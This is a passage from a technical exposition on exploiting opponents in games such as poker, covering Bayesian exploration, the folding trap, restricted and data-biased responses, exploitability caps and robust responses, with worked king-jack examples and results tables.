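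Both types bet big on half their hands, so the bet itself is no evidence of his type. After a big bet, the chance of a jack is 0.4. Calling is worth 0.4 × 11 - 0.6 × 11 = -2.2 and folding is worth -1, so a player who considers only this hand will fold. After a small bet, the chance of a jack is 0.6, and calling is worth 0.6 × 2 - 0.4 × 2 = 0.4.

Now suppose he has bet big and there is one more hand to come. If she folds, she learns nothing. In the last hand she will fold to a big bet and call a small one, which averages (-1 + 0.4)/2 = -0.3. If she calls, his card identifies his type:

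- Against the backward type, she will call a big bet and win 11, or fold to a small bet and lose 1. The average is 5.
- Against the honest type, she will fold to a big bet and lose 1, or call a small bet and win 2. The average is 0.5.

If she calls, the last hand is therefore worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 2.3 to her before she sees the card. Calling costs her 1.2 in this hand and adds 2.6 to the value of the next, so she should call.

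Information is valuable to her only if it could change what she does. If he shows a king, she plays the last hand as she would have without seeing it, so all of that gain comes from the 40% chance that he shows a jack.

A longer match justifies more of these calls, but not all of them. If the backward type has probability p, calling a big bet costs 10 - 22p more than folding. With one hand to come, the call is worth making when p is above 0.35. This threshold falls with more hands to come, but never below 2/7 (about 0.29). If p is below 2/7, she does better to wait for a small bet, which she would call anyway and which reveals his type at no extra cost.

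### The posterior as part of the state

The same reasoning extends to a match of any length. Let b be the player's belief and Vₙ(b) the most she can expect to earn over n more hands. Then V₀ = 0 and

Vₙ(b) = max over s of [u(s, b) + Σ over o of P(o | s, b) × Vₙ₋₁(b′)].

Here s is her strategy for the next hand and u(s, b) is its expected payoff in that hand. The sum runs over every observation o she might make, and b′ is her posterior after o. In the example, calling every bet in the first of two hands loses an average of 0.9 and always reveals the type, so it is worth -0.9 + 2.3 = 1.4. Folding to big bets loses 0.3 and reveals the type half the time, so it is worth -0.3 + (2.3 - 0.3)/2 = 0.7.

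If her strategy doesn't influence what she observes, as in the original king-jack game, the sum is the same for every s and so doesn't affect her choice.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that the value of information appears automatically once the belief is part of the state, so the equation contains no separate reward for curiosity. The paper treats this kind of planning and Harsanyi's approach to unknown games as the same device, in which a chance move at the start draws the unknown and the players see only part of the result.

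### Why exact planning is rarely possible

The player would have to work out the value of every belief she might reach. Suppose she doesn't know how often the opponent bets big with each card, and he still shows his card after a call. Her belief then depends on six counts: how many big and small bets she folded to, and how many of each size she called when he had a king and when he had a jack. Even in this game with two cards and two bet sizes, these counts can take about 2.9 billion combinations of values after 200 hands. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) notes that planning over beliefs is PSPACE-hard in general, which means nobody knows an efficient method for it and probably none exists.

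Planning is harder still when the opponent reacts, because the state must then include whatever part of the history he responds to. If he also holds beliefs about the player, she needs beliefs about his beliefs, and so on. According to *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025), planning over beliefs is common for a single player but has no widely used equivalent for several players.

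Most practical methods therefore look only a little way ahead. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, an agent deciding whether to ask a question or shoot at a hidden target compares its chance of a hit now with the discounted chance it expects to have after hearing the answer. This one-step lookahead can undervalue information that becomes useful only after several observations. In the earlier example with the bluffing and honest types, the player needed to see two big bets before she changed her reply. If observing each bet had carried a fee, a player who looked one observation ahead would not have paid for the first.

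If the player has a short list of possible types, she can instead try to rule them out. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) considers opponents who react to the player's last m actions. If the opponent doesn't randomise, she can play m actions to which at least two of the remaining types would respond differently, rule out at least one, and repeat until one is left. The number of rounds this takes grows with m times the number of types. For opponents who randomise, the paper gives a method that guarantees about half of the best possible payoff, minus a loss from learning that grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

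### The folding trap

A player who never risks a loss to learn about an opponent can keep a false belief indefinitely. Vexbot came to predict that its opponent would hold the winning hand every time, and it folded too often to correct the prediction. Southey and colleagues attribute this to Vexbot's lack of a prior, which let it predict play that no strategy in the game could produce.

A prior makes the trap less likely but does not remove it. Suppose the king-jack opponent always bets big, so half of his big bets come from jacks and calling breaks even. The player starts as if she had already seen two kings and two jacks behind big bets. She calls the first bet and sees a king. Her estimate of the chance of a jack falls to 2/5, below the 5/11 she needs to call. If she considers only the current hand, she folds for the rest of the match and loses $1 each time.

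If she makes the opposite mistake and thinks he bluffs more than he does, she calls, sees his kings and revises her estimate. She gets no such evidence when she underestimates his bluffing, because she folds and doesn't see his cards.

She can escape this by planning ahead. After that first king, another call costs her $1.20 more than folding. The call has a 2/5 chance of revealing a jack, which would raise her estimate to 1/2 and make each later call worth $1 more than folding. If she expects at least four more big bets after this one, the call gains more than it costs. She might still stop after a long run of kings, but she would then have more evidence for stopping.

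### How long to explore in a short match

Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, measured how much exploration is worthwhile in a short match. Their player moved first in two-player Kuhn poker against six fixed opponents, each with a different best response. It explored for a set number of hands, then stopped learning and played a best response to its MAP estimate for the rest of the match. In the main tests, it explored with a strategy designed to force as many showdowns as possible, regardless of how much it lost by doing so.

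Against a typical opponent, she needed about 200 hands of exploration before her response earned close to the maximum, and more against most of the others. Hoehn and colleagues conclude that a player cannot achieve maximal exploitation in a short match, even in a game this small. Even without it, switching at hand 50 gave close to the best total winnings in matches of 100, 200 and 400 hands, against all six opponents. The researchers say the same of 50-hand matches, but there, switching at hand 50 would mean never exploiting the opponent.

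They also found a way to explore without giving up any guaranteed winnings. The first player in Kuhn poker has many equilibrium strategies that are equally safe, but some are more active than others. In the least active, she never bets first. In the most active, she bets with every king and a third of her jacks, and if she checks with a queen and he bets, she calls two times in three instead of one in three. The more active strategies show her more of how the opponent plays, and exploring with them led to higher total winnings. A player should therefore check whether an equally safe strategy would provide the information she wants before giving up winnings to get it.

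The prior affected how quickly exploration produced a benefit. Against one opponent, priors equivalent to two imaginary observations did clearly better than priors equivalent to twenty, and a strong prior centred far from that opponent's true strategy did worst.

### When exploration risks a large penalty

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, applied planning over beliefs to agents who share the same payoff but do not know it in advance. In their penalty game, each agent picks one of three actions and both receive the average payoff shown:

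| | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | 10 | 0 | -20 |
| b1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| b2 | -20 | 0 | 10 |

The agents can settle on either of two outcomes that earn 10, but while they are learning they may aim for different ones and lose 20. The safe middle choice earns only 2. Earlier methods pushed agents towards an outcome worth 10 regardless of how much they lost while learning.

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tested two approximations. One looks a single step ahead and then treats the belief as fixed. The other adds to each action's estimated value a bonus for what the agent would gain, on average, from learning the action's true value. The bonus is zero unless that knowledge would change the agent's choice. The bonus is quick to compute but too large, because trying an action once rarely reveals its true value.

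With a discount factor of 0.95, which makes each round worth 5% less than the one before, the agents using the bonus settled on a 10 in 25 of 30 runs, and the one-step planners did so in 14. The methods that pushed for a 10 reached it in nearly every run but accumulated much less discounted reward than either Bayesian method. When the penalty was raised to 100 and the Bayesian agents had better information about the possible rewards, they settled for the 2 in most runs and still accumulated much more reward than the other methods. Earning 10 instead of 2 forever is worth 8/0.05 = 160 at this discount factor, so two failed attempts that lose 102 each would more than cancel the gain.

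An agent that explores optimally may never find the best long-run strategy, and may be right not to look for it. The bonus did not always give agents an advantage. When the discount factor was 0.75, they did worse than WoLF-PHC, a general learning algorithm with no special method for choosing between equilibria. The Bayesian agents also predicted their partners' actions from past frequencies, which treats a partner's strategy as fixed even when the partner is learning too.

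### Thompson's response as a cheap substitute

Thompson's response explores without any planning, because it sometimes plays as if the opponent were a less likely type. How well this works depends on what the player would learn about the opponent without exploring.

The table again uses the backward and honest types, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. It gives the player's average total shortfall in dollars over a long match, compared with someone who knew the type from the start. In the last column, the opponent shows his card only after the player calls a big bet, and she does not see the results of her other hands.

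| Method | Card shown after any call | Card shown only after a called big bet |
|---|---|---|
| Planning over beliefs | 3.20 | 6.40 |
| Best response to each hand alone | 5.20 | 2.60 per hand, without end |
| Thompson's response | 6.24 | 15.60 |

When any call reveals the card, Thompson's response does worse than a player who considers one hand at a time and never explores deliberately. That player learns her opponent's type from the first small bet she calls. Thompson's response learns no faster, because it sometimes folds to small bets, and it makes more mistakes in the meantime.

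When only a called big bet reveals the card, the player who considers one hand at a time is stuck in the folding trap. Thompson's response calls 40% of big bets, so it eventually escapes. It outperforms her in matches of three or more hands, but its shortfall is still more than twice the planner's. It explores in proportion to the probability of each type, regardless of what a call costs or how many hands remain, so it is just as likely to call in the last hand, when the information is useless.

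### Training a network to explore

Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, moved the planning into training. Their agent, MeLIBA, plays many games against opponents drawn from the prior. One network learns to predict what the opponent will do next, and in doing so learns to summarise the play so far as a belief with a mean and a variance. A second network receives that belief and the state of the game, and learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward over the whole game. If an early action that sacrifices reward tends to bring more later, training reinforces it, and the agent doesn't have to search through future beliefs during play.

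One test of MeLIBA used thirteen rounds of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve. The opponent swerved only after the agent had swerved once, twice or three times in a row, depending on the opponent's type. MeLIBA learned the optimal plan, which is to keep swerving until the opponent swerves too, revealing its type, and then exploit that type. LIOM, an earlier method that acts on a random sample from the belief, performed poorly. It also used a less suitable model of the opponent, but a version of MeLIBA that had a similar handicap and access to the whole belief still beat it by a large margin.

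In a second game, where the agent and a partner collected coloured coins, acting on a sample made no difference. Both methods scored about 10, compared with 7.7 for a network with memory but no explicit model of its partner. The agent could watch its partner's choices whatever it did, so it had little need to explore.

More recent work also trains on the final payoff. In *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games*, Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026) started from a fixed set of pursuit policies, each trained to catch one type of evader. A common way to choose among such policies is a MAP response, in which a classifier identifies the most likely evader at every step and the pursuer uses the matching policy. They compared this with a selector trained to choose whichever policy leads to the highest return. The selector achieved higher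 returns, even after they retrained the classifier on the situations its own choices produced. The selector often picked a policy that did not match the true evader.

Uncertainty about the evader explains only part of that result. A policy trained to run a chase from the start may do badly when it takes over halfway through, so the policy that matches the evader's type can be the wrong choice even when that type is certain.

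Another approach is to reward the agent directly for gaining information. In *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation*, Shih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give their agent a bonus for reducing its uncertainty about a map's hidden rules and scoring areas, and shrink the bonus over five matches. Such a bonus rewards learning even facts that will never affect a decision, whereas planning over beliefs gives those facts no value.

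## Limiting the loss if the model is wrong

A player can explore carefully and update correctly but still have the wrong model of her opponent. He may have changed how he plays, or she may never have considered his strategy. A best response doesn't protect her against this, because it is chosen only to do well against the model.

A best response to one opponent can lose heavily to another. Johanson and colleagues built best responses to seven Texas hold'em programs. Each beat the program it was built for, by between 33 and 2,170 thousandths of a bet per hand, but against the other six programs they lost 35 of 42 pairings. The response to the weak program A60 lost 701 to another weak program, A80, almost as much as a player loses by folding every hand. An approximate equilibrium player, which used no model of its opponent, won 56 on average, while the averages for the seven best responses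 ranged from a loss of 148 to a win of 3.

Responses built for three similar programs, S1239, S1399 and S2298, accounted for all seven wins in the 42 pairings. The first two programs differ only in how long the same equilibrium computation ran, but the response to S1399 beat S1239 by 75, while the response built for S1239 beat it by 106. This small difference between the model and the opponent reduced the winnings by almost a third.

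### Small errors and large ones

These results seem to conflict with Ganzfried and Sun's proof that a slightly wrong model lowers the player's payoff only slightly. They show that if the model's probability for each of the opponent's complete plans is off by less than δ, the payoff of any reply changes by less than M × N × δ, where M is the largest amount the player can win or lose and N is the number of plans.

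In the king-jack game, M is 11 and N is 4, so errors below 0.01 change her payoff by less than 0.44. The limit soon becomes useless in larger games, because an opponent with just twenty information sets and two actions at each has more than a million plans. Texas hold'em has far more information sets than that.

The proof also covers only opponents who are close to the model. Suppose the player estimates that the king-jack opponent bluffs with 84% of his jacks. She calls every big bet and expects to earn -0.72, which is 0.03 more than the equilibrium strategy earns. If he really bluffs with 82%, she earns -0.81, slightly less than she expected. If he never bluffs, she earns -4.50. Exploitability measures the loss from this larger error, so a reply can be safe against small errors and still be very exploitable.

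### A cap on exploitability

McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, proposed that the player decide in advance how much she is willing to risk. They call a strategy ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. Among all ε-safe strategies, she plays the one that earns most against her model. If ε is zero, she must play an equilibrium strategy, and if it is large enough, she can play the best response to her model.

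Suppose the king-jack player thinks her opponent bluffs with every jack. If she calls a fraction c of big bets, with c at least 1/4, she does worst against an opponent who never bluffs. She earns 0.5 - 5c against him, so her exploitability is 5c - 1.25. Against the constant bluffer she earns c - 1, which is c - 1/4 more than the value of the game. Each extra dollar she earns against the bluffer raises her exploitability by five dollars. If she caps her exploitability at $0.50, she can call 35% of big bets, which gains her $0.10 per hand if the model is right.

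The trade is much better if she thinks he is honest, because she then wants to call fewer big bets:

| Share of big bets called | Gain against the honest type | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0% | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Accepting the first 0.15 of exploitability adds 0.75 to her gain, while accepting another 0.60 adds only 0.50. As long as she calls at least 10% of big bets, the worst an opponent can do is bluff with every jack. If she calls less often than that, he can also hurt her by betting small with his kings, since she calls small bets.

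A player who caps her exploitability first makes the deviations from equilibrium that gain the most per unit of exploitability, so each further unit adds no more gain than the one before. The king-jack game has few deviations to choose from, but a large game has thousands of information sets, and she can often get much of the gain by deviating only where it risks little.

### Moving the cap with the results

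A fixed cap is too tight when the model is good and too loose when it is bad. McCracken and Bowling therefore adjust it after every round:

next cap = current cap + a small allowance + (expected result - value of the game).

The expected result is what her mixed strategy earns on average against the action the opponent actually took, so luck in her own random choices doesn't change the cap. If the opponent punishes her as much as possible in every round, she loses the whole cap each time, and the next cap is only the new allowance. Her total expected loss therefore can't exceed the sum of the allowances. For rock-paper-scissors, McCracken and Bowling set the allowance in round t at 1/t, which adds up to about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds.

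They tested the rule on 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition. Each program recommended a throw, and the capped player made that throw as often as the cap allowed. With a cap of 0.1, for example, it could make the recommended throw 43% of the time instead of 33%. Every program played 1,000 rounds against each of the others and against a player who threw at random.

The cap significantly raised the total scores of 15 programs and significantly lowered none. Peterbot's total rose from -19,674 to 101. RussRocker4's average loss to Iocaine Powder, the strongest entrant, fell from 519 points per match to 14. RussRocker4 still beat the weak programs by as much as before, and it rose from eleventh place to fourth. Iocaine Powder did not benefit from the cap, but its score barely fell.

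McCracken and Bowling compare the method to insurance. In matches that a program was already winning, the method reduced its winnings by about 4.5 points on average. Two programs' winnings fell far more against Peterbot, one from 803 to 279. McCracken and Bowling suggest that slightly different play can provoke a different style in the opponent, which no cap on exploitability accounts for.

Their guarantee also assumes that an action affects only the current round's reward. Finding the best strategy under a cap takes so much computation that Johanson and colleagues call it infeasible even for moderately sized games.

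### Risking only what the opponent has given away

With the allowances, a player can finish with slightly less than the equilibrium strategy guarantees. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) uses a stricter rule, under which a player risks only what she has already gained from the opponent's mistakes, so her expected total never falls below the value of the game.

Suppose the king-jack opponent shows his card after every hand, and the player starts with the equilibrium strategy, calling a quarter of big bets. The opponent bets small with a king. She calls and loses $2, but she would have lost an average of $3.50 if he had bet big, so she gains $1.50 from his mistake. If she thinks he is honest, she can now call only 10% of big bets for ten hands, risking $0.15 per hand. If she is right, she earns an average of $0.75 per hand more than the value of the game, which adds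 to what she can risk later.

She can safely risk only what she has gained from his mistakes, which may be less than she has won. If he bets small with a jack, she wins $2, but she would also have averaged $2 if he had bet big, so his choice gained her nothing. She won the $2 because he drew a jack, and if she risked it she could lose the guarantee.

The rule can also leave her with nothing to risk. Against the equilibrium strategy, the opponent loses nothing by bluffing with every jack or by never bluffing. If he also bets big with every king, she never receives a gift, so the rule holds her to the equilibrium strategy for the whole match, however sure she is of his type. The same is true in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who throws at random earns zero against everyone. McCracken and Bowling's allowance avoids this problem by letting her risk a little before she has received a gift.

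Both rules require knowing the value of the game and how to guarantee it. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Jeary and Turrini (2023) point out that safe exploitation has worked in small games, where the equilibrium is typically known in advance. In no-limit Texas hold'em, successful programs compute an equilibrium only for a simplified version of the game.

Protecting the total payoff is a different aim from winning more with an imperfect model. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) distinguishes these aims and notes that most earlier methods achieve only one.

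### Restricted responses

Johanson and colleagues found a way to limit exploitability in games too large for McCracken and Bowling's method. The player chooses a probability p that reflects how far she trusts her model of the opponent. She then solves a modified game that begins with a random draw that she can't see. With probability p the opponent must follow the model for the whole hand, and otherwise he can play anything. Her equilibrium strategy in this modified game is the restricted response, which is an equilibrium strategy for the original game when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1.

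The advantage is that an ordinary equilibrium solver can compute the response. Johanson and colleagues computed each one in less than a day on a single processor, for a simplified version of hold'em with about 6.45 billion states.

They also prove that a restricted response is the best strategy against the model among all those that are no more exploitable. Let σ be a restricted response with exploitability ε, and let v be the value of the game. The free part of the opponent hurts her as much as possible, so she earns

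p × u(σ, model) + (1 - p) × (v - ε).

Any other strategy with exploitability of at most ε would earn at least v - ε against that free part. If it also earned more than σ against the model, it would earn more than σ in the modified game, so σ would not be her best reply.

Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, add a limit on the exploitability itself. An equilibrium strategy would earn at least v in the modified game, so σ must too. Rearranging the expression gives

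exploitability ≤ gain against the model × p/(1 - p).

When p is 0.5, she never risks more than she would gain if the model were right, but when p is 0.9, she may risk up to nine times that gain.

In the king-jack game, the response to the bluffing type jumps at p = 5/6. Below that value she calls a quarter of big bets, and above it she calls them all. At exactly 5/6, every calling frequency c from 1/4 to 1 is a restricted response, and her exploitability is five times her gain, the most the limit allows. A player who wants a compromise has to set a cap directly, because changing p won't produce one.

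The threshold is 5/6, the same as under the two-type belief. If she calls everything, the free opponent hurts her most by playing honestly, so p works like the probability of the bluffing type. Below 5/6, a player who believes in the two types folds to every big bet, while the restricted response still calls a quarter of them, because a free opponent would start bluffing if she always folded.

Against the honest type, intermediate values of p do produce a compromise. She calls 25% of big bets if p is below 1/6, 10% if p is between 1/6 and 6/11, and none if p is above 6/11.

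### What restricted responses earned in Texas hold'em

Johanson and colleagues repeated their tournament with restricted responses, choosing p for each so that its exploitability was about 100. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a bet per hand. The averages cover all seven programs and the approximate equilibrium player:

| Program modelled | Best response against it | Best response on average | Restricted response against it | Restricted response on average | Equilibrium player against it |
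|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | -129 | 85 | 43 | 36 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | -14 | 234 | 57 | 123 |
| A60 | 2,170 | -142 | 582 | 78 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | -148 | 293 | 46 | 41 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 | 70 |
| S1399 | 118 | -11 | 112 | 58 | 68 |
| S2298 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 | 17 |

The restricted responses won 36 of 42 pairings against programs they were not built for, while the best responses won seven. The cap reduced winnings most against A60 and A80, which make the largest mistakes, and hardly at all against the three S programs. The restricted response to S1399 beat S1239 by 105, only 6 less than the response to S1239 itself. Johanson and colleagues conclude that the method exploits only general weaknesses, which similar programs share.

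Averaged over all seven, the restricted responses won about 56, the same as the equilibrium player, so picking one of them at random would have gained nothing overall. The benefit comes from picking the right response, and the restriction limits the loss if the pick is wrong.

To test this, Johanson and colleagues let a program choose among four restricted responses during 1,000-hand matches. The program favoured the response that had earned the most so far but kept trying the others. Against two competition programs that none of the four responses was designed for, it won more than the equilibrium player did. It did poorly when it chose among four best responses instead.

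Ganzfried and Sun object that the method is too cautious, because it assumes the opponent will find the most damaging reply. If the player is fairly confident in her model, they prefer to protect her only against opponents who differ slightly from it, so the worst case covers a small set of beliefs instead of every possible strategy.

### Trusting the model more where there is more evidence

Using a single p assumes that every part of the model is equally reliable. But in poker, the player sees the opponent make some decisions thousands of times and others never. Johanson and Bowling found that, as a result, restricted responses have problems beyond the overfitting observed against the over-aggressive program Orange.

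With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the responses both more exploitable and less profitable against Orange. Games between Orange and Probe, a simple program that never folds and so forces its opponent into many different situations, produced useful responses. A million games of Orange against itself did not, because they left too many situations unobserved.

Their solution, the data biased response, sets the trust separately at each information set. If the player has seen the opponent act there n times, he must follow the model with a probability that depends on n, and otherwise he acts freely. Where she has no observations, the trust is zero and she prepares for the worst. Johanson and Bowling tried four functions, each multiplied by an overall maximum between 0 and 1:

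| Function | Trust after n observations |
|---|---|
| 1-Step | Full after one observation |
| 10-Step | None until ten, then full |
| 0-10 Linear | n/10, and full from ten onwards |
| 1-Curve | n/(n + 1) |

The 1-Step responses still overfitted, because they relied on frequencies based on only a few observations. The other three did not overfit even with the maximum at 1. In further tests, the linear function worked with any amount of data from 100 games to a million. With 100 or 1,000 games, the improvement over equilibrium was very small, but the responses became only slightly more exploitable as long as the maximum stayed below 1. They also benefited from data on games Orange played against itself, though less than from data on games against Probe.

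The curve has a Bayesian meaning. With a Dirichlet prior whose counts add up to s, the player's posterior mean after n observations is

n/(n + s) × observed frequency + s/(n + s) × prior mean.

If a player doesn't know which prior to use, she can prepare for the one that hurts her most. The worst prior mean then plays the same role as the free opponent in a data biased response with trust n/(n + s). Johanson and Bowling prove that the two problems have the same solution when the priors are independent across information sets and have a strength of at most s. With a larger s, she needs more observations to reach the same trust. If the opponent has raised in three of ten decisions and s is 5, she has to prepare for any raising probability between 20% and 53%.

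In the king-jack game with cards shown, suppose the opponent has bet big with every card so far. With s at 1, the player calls a quarter of big bets until she has seen six jacks, because until then the worst prior keeps the estimate of q at or below 5/6. After that, she calls every big bet. With s at 5, she needs to see 26 jacks before she does so. A restricted response with a fixed p would be the same after one jack as after a thousand.

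This Bayesian reading holds only if every hand reveals the opponent's cards, as in Johanson and Bowling's data.

### Games too large to solve at once

All these methods solve the whole game, or a simplified version of it, before play begins. The strongest poker programs instead solve a few moves ahead during the hand and use a value function, usually a trained neural network, to estimate what the rest of the hand is worth. Milec and colleagues combined this kind of search with restricted responses, so the player can respond to a new model immediately.

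It is difficult to keep the later searches consistent with the earlier ones. When a program solves the next part of a hand, it has to allow for an opponent who would have played differently earlier. Existing programs do this by adding a few artificial moves at the start of each part. Milec and colleagues show that these additions fail when the player deliberately accepts some exploitability. In one of their examples, a deviation exposes the player to a loss of 3. One standard method estimates the loss at 3.5, so she exploits too little, and another estimates it at 2, so she takes more risk than she intended.

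They solve the problem by keeping every part of the game already searched on the way to the current decision. The searches grow longer as the hand goes on, which is manageable in poker but not in a long game such as Stratego. Their limit on exploitability still holds, with extra terms for errors in the value function.

In Leduc hold'em with p set to 0.5, the limit allowed exploitability to equal the gain, but it rarely reached a tenth of the gain. The responses could earn more than twice as much as the equilibrium strategy that did best against each opponent, while remaining almost unexploitable. An inaccurate value function weakened the protection, and against nearly optimal opponents the exploitability could exceed the gain.

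Milec and colleagues also beat SlumBot, a strong program for no-limit Texas hold'em, by 1.774 big blinds per hand. But they used an unprotected best response, and SlumBot's creator had given them its strategy. The result shows that the search can exploit a known opponent in a full-size game, but it doesn't show how well a restricted response would do there.

### Checking the finished strategy

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, combine restricted responses with a direct check on exploitability. Their agent starts with an equilibrium strategy. At set points during the match it goes through four steps:

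1. It groups similar information sets and counts the opponent's actions in each group. In Leduc hold'em it uses twelve groups, based on the betting round, the strength of the hand and whether the opponent faces a raise.
2. It computes a confidence interval for the frequency of each action. A deviation counts as confirmed only when the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. The intervals stay valid however often the agent looks at them, and against a fixed opponent the chance of even one false alarm in the match is at most 5%.
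3. It builds a cautious model from the confirmed deviations and computes restricted responses for several values of p. If the equilibrium raises 30% of the time and the interval runs from 45% to 65%, the model assumes an increase of only 15 points.
4. It calculates the exact exploitability of each complete strategy before using it. If the result exceeds a budget, here 0.15 chips per hand, the agent discards the strategy and falls back to a lower p.

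The model affects which strategies the agent considers, but not the check in the fourth step. A wrong model can therefore reduce the agent's winnings, but it can't raise its expected loss above the budget.

Li and Huang tested the agent in Leduc hold'em against 24 opponents. Half played an equilibrium strategy except for one or two blunders, and the other half deviated slightly at every decision. Each match lasted 800 hands. The table gives the average gain per hand over the value of the game in the last fifth of the match, and the highest exploitability of any strategy played:

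| Method | Gain | Worst exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Simple mixing | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Li and Huang's agent | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| All-or-nothing gate | 0.034 | Not certified |

The gate plays an equilibrium strategy and occasionally tests a suspected weakness. It switches to a full best response only when its winnings from these tests prove that the weakness is real. It lost money to three opponents because it kept paying for tests that never established whether the weakness was real.

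In simple mixing, the player flips a coin before each hand to decide whether to play a best response to the model or an equilibrium strategy. In the king-jack game, mixing can produce every possible compromise between the two, because the player chooses only the share of big bets. In a larger game, mixing scales up all the deviations from equilibrium together, including those that risk a lot for almost no gain. A restricted response can leave those out. With the same model and p at 0.5, Li and Huang measured a worst exploitability of 2.04 for mixing and about 0.15 for the restricted response.

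The new method has less of an advantage over a fixed p of 0.5, which earned almost as much and also stayed under 0.15. A fixed p doesn't guarantee this, though, and on a smaller set of opponents, a fixed p of 0.7 reached 0.248. The main benefit of the check is that the player doesn't have to guess a safe p in advance.

McCracken and Bowling's cap holds against every opponent, whatever the model, and Milec and colleagues' limit uses the gain against the model, which the player can calculate even if the model is false. Li and Huang are therefore too harsh when they argue that earlier guarantees depend on how a response is built and so weaken when the model is wrong. The new check replaces a loose limit with an exact figure. In Leduc hold'em, it took 3 milliseconds, compared with 6.6 seconds to compute the response.

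### The audit and its limits

To test the protection, Li and Huang played the agent against three opponents that changed strategy during the match. The first always knew the agent's strategy and played a best response to it. Against this opponent, the agent's worst expected loss in a hand was 0.063 chips, exactly the exploitability it had calculated. Without a budget, the agent lost an average of 1.79 chips per hand. The second opponent pretended to have a weakness, then punished the agent for exploiting it. The agent lost 0.009 chips per hand to this opponent with the budget and 1.25 without it. The third played an equilibrium strategy for 400 hands before deviating.

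Li and Huang repeated these tests in Liar's Dice and in a version of Leduc hold'em with five card ranks instead of three. In all 36,000 hands, the agent's expected loss stayed within the calculated limit, allowing for a small numerical error. The tests mostly confirm that the program works as intended, since no opponent can cause a larger expected loss than the exactly calculated exploitability.

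The budget applies to each hand separately, so a limit of 0.15 chips per hand permits an expected loss of 120 chips over 800 hands. Unlike McCracken and Bowling's moving cap, Li and Huang's budget doesn't shrink after losses. The exact check also requires searching the whole game, which is impossible in full-size poker.

The agent's other weakness is that it needs a lot of evidence. In 800 hands it exploited only two of the twelve opponents that deviated slightly at every decision, although a best response would have gained 0.20 to 1.84 per hand against them. Li and Huang estimate that confirming a rise in one frequency from 10% to 28% takes about a thousand observations, while 800 hands give 40 to 155 for each group. With a different kind of interval, the agent acted against one of the twelve after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In the five-rank game, it acted against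 none, one and four after the same numbers of hands.

The agent can also miss large mistakes if they occur in rare situations. Three opponents in the five-rank game blundered so badly that a best response would have gained at least 1.30 per hand. The agent gained nothing from them in 800 hands, because it hardly ever saw the situation in which they blundered. In a match of two or three hundred hands, an agent that waits for this much evidence would usually play the equilibrium strategy throughout.

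## Guarding against errors in the belief itself

The protections described so far prepare the player for an opponent who doesn't follow her model at all. Sometimes she trusts her list of types and doubts only the probabilities she gives them. In the king-jack game, for example, she based the 0.6 probability of the bluffing type on a rough impression of the people at this table.

She can allow for such errors with an ambiguity set, a set of beliefs close to her posterior. Her distributionally robust response is the strategy with the highest expected payoff under the worst belief in the set. Let p be the posterior, d a measure of the distance between two beliefs, and r the radius, the largest distance she allows for. She then solves

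max over σ of [min over q of Σ_t q(t) u(σ, t)], where q is any belief with d(q, p) ≤ r.

*Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) orders responses of this kind by how much the player trusts the belief. When the radius is zero, the set contains only the posterior, so the robust response is the Bayesian best response. When the radius is large enough to include every belief, the posterior no longer matters, and the player prepares for whichever listed type hurts her most. Unlike a restricted response, this one assumes that the opponent is always one of the listed types.

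### Three stages in the king-jack game

Take the bluffing and honest types again, and suppose the player thinks her probability for the bluffing type could be off by 0.05 in either direction. Her choice before each hand depends on how many big bets she has seen:

| Big bets seen | Probability of the bluffing type | Range | Bayesian player | Robust player | Robust player's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
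| 0 | 0.600 | 0.550 to 0.650 | Folds | Folds | -0.48 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.700 to 0.800 | Folds | Folds | -0.70 |
| 2 | 0.857 | 0.807 to 0.907 | Calls all | Calls a quarter | -0.75 |
| 3 | 0.923 | 0.873 to 0.973 | Calls all | Calls all | -0.57 |

The two players differ only after two big bets, when the range includes 5/6. To see why, let b be the probability of the bluffing type. If she calls a fraction c of big bets, her expected payoff is

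0.5 - 1.5b + (6b - 5)c.

An adversary who sees c and then picks the worst b in the range would choose the lowest value if c is above 1/4, because her payoff then rises with b, and the highest if c is below 1/4, because her payoff then falls with b. At exactly 1/4, the equilibrium frequency, she earns -0.75 whatever he picks.

If the whole range lies below 5/6, then 6b - 5 is negative for every b he could pick, so she should fold. If the whole range lies above 5/6, she should call everything. If the range extends to both sides of 5/6, her best choice is the equilibrium calling frequency of 1/4. If she calls more often, he picks the low end of the range, where calling loses money compared with folding. If she calls less often, he picks the high end, where folding loses money compared with calling.

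Being unsure of the opponent's type did not make her hedge, but being unsure of the probabilities does. Hedging in that hand costs her an average of $0.11 if her posterior is right, but saves her $0.12 compared with calling everything if the true probability is 0.807.

### What each distance allows

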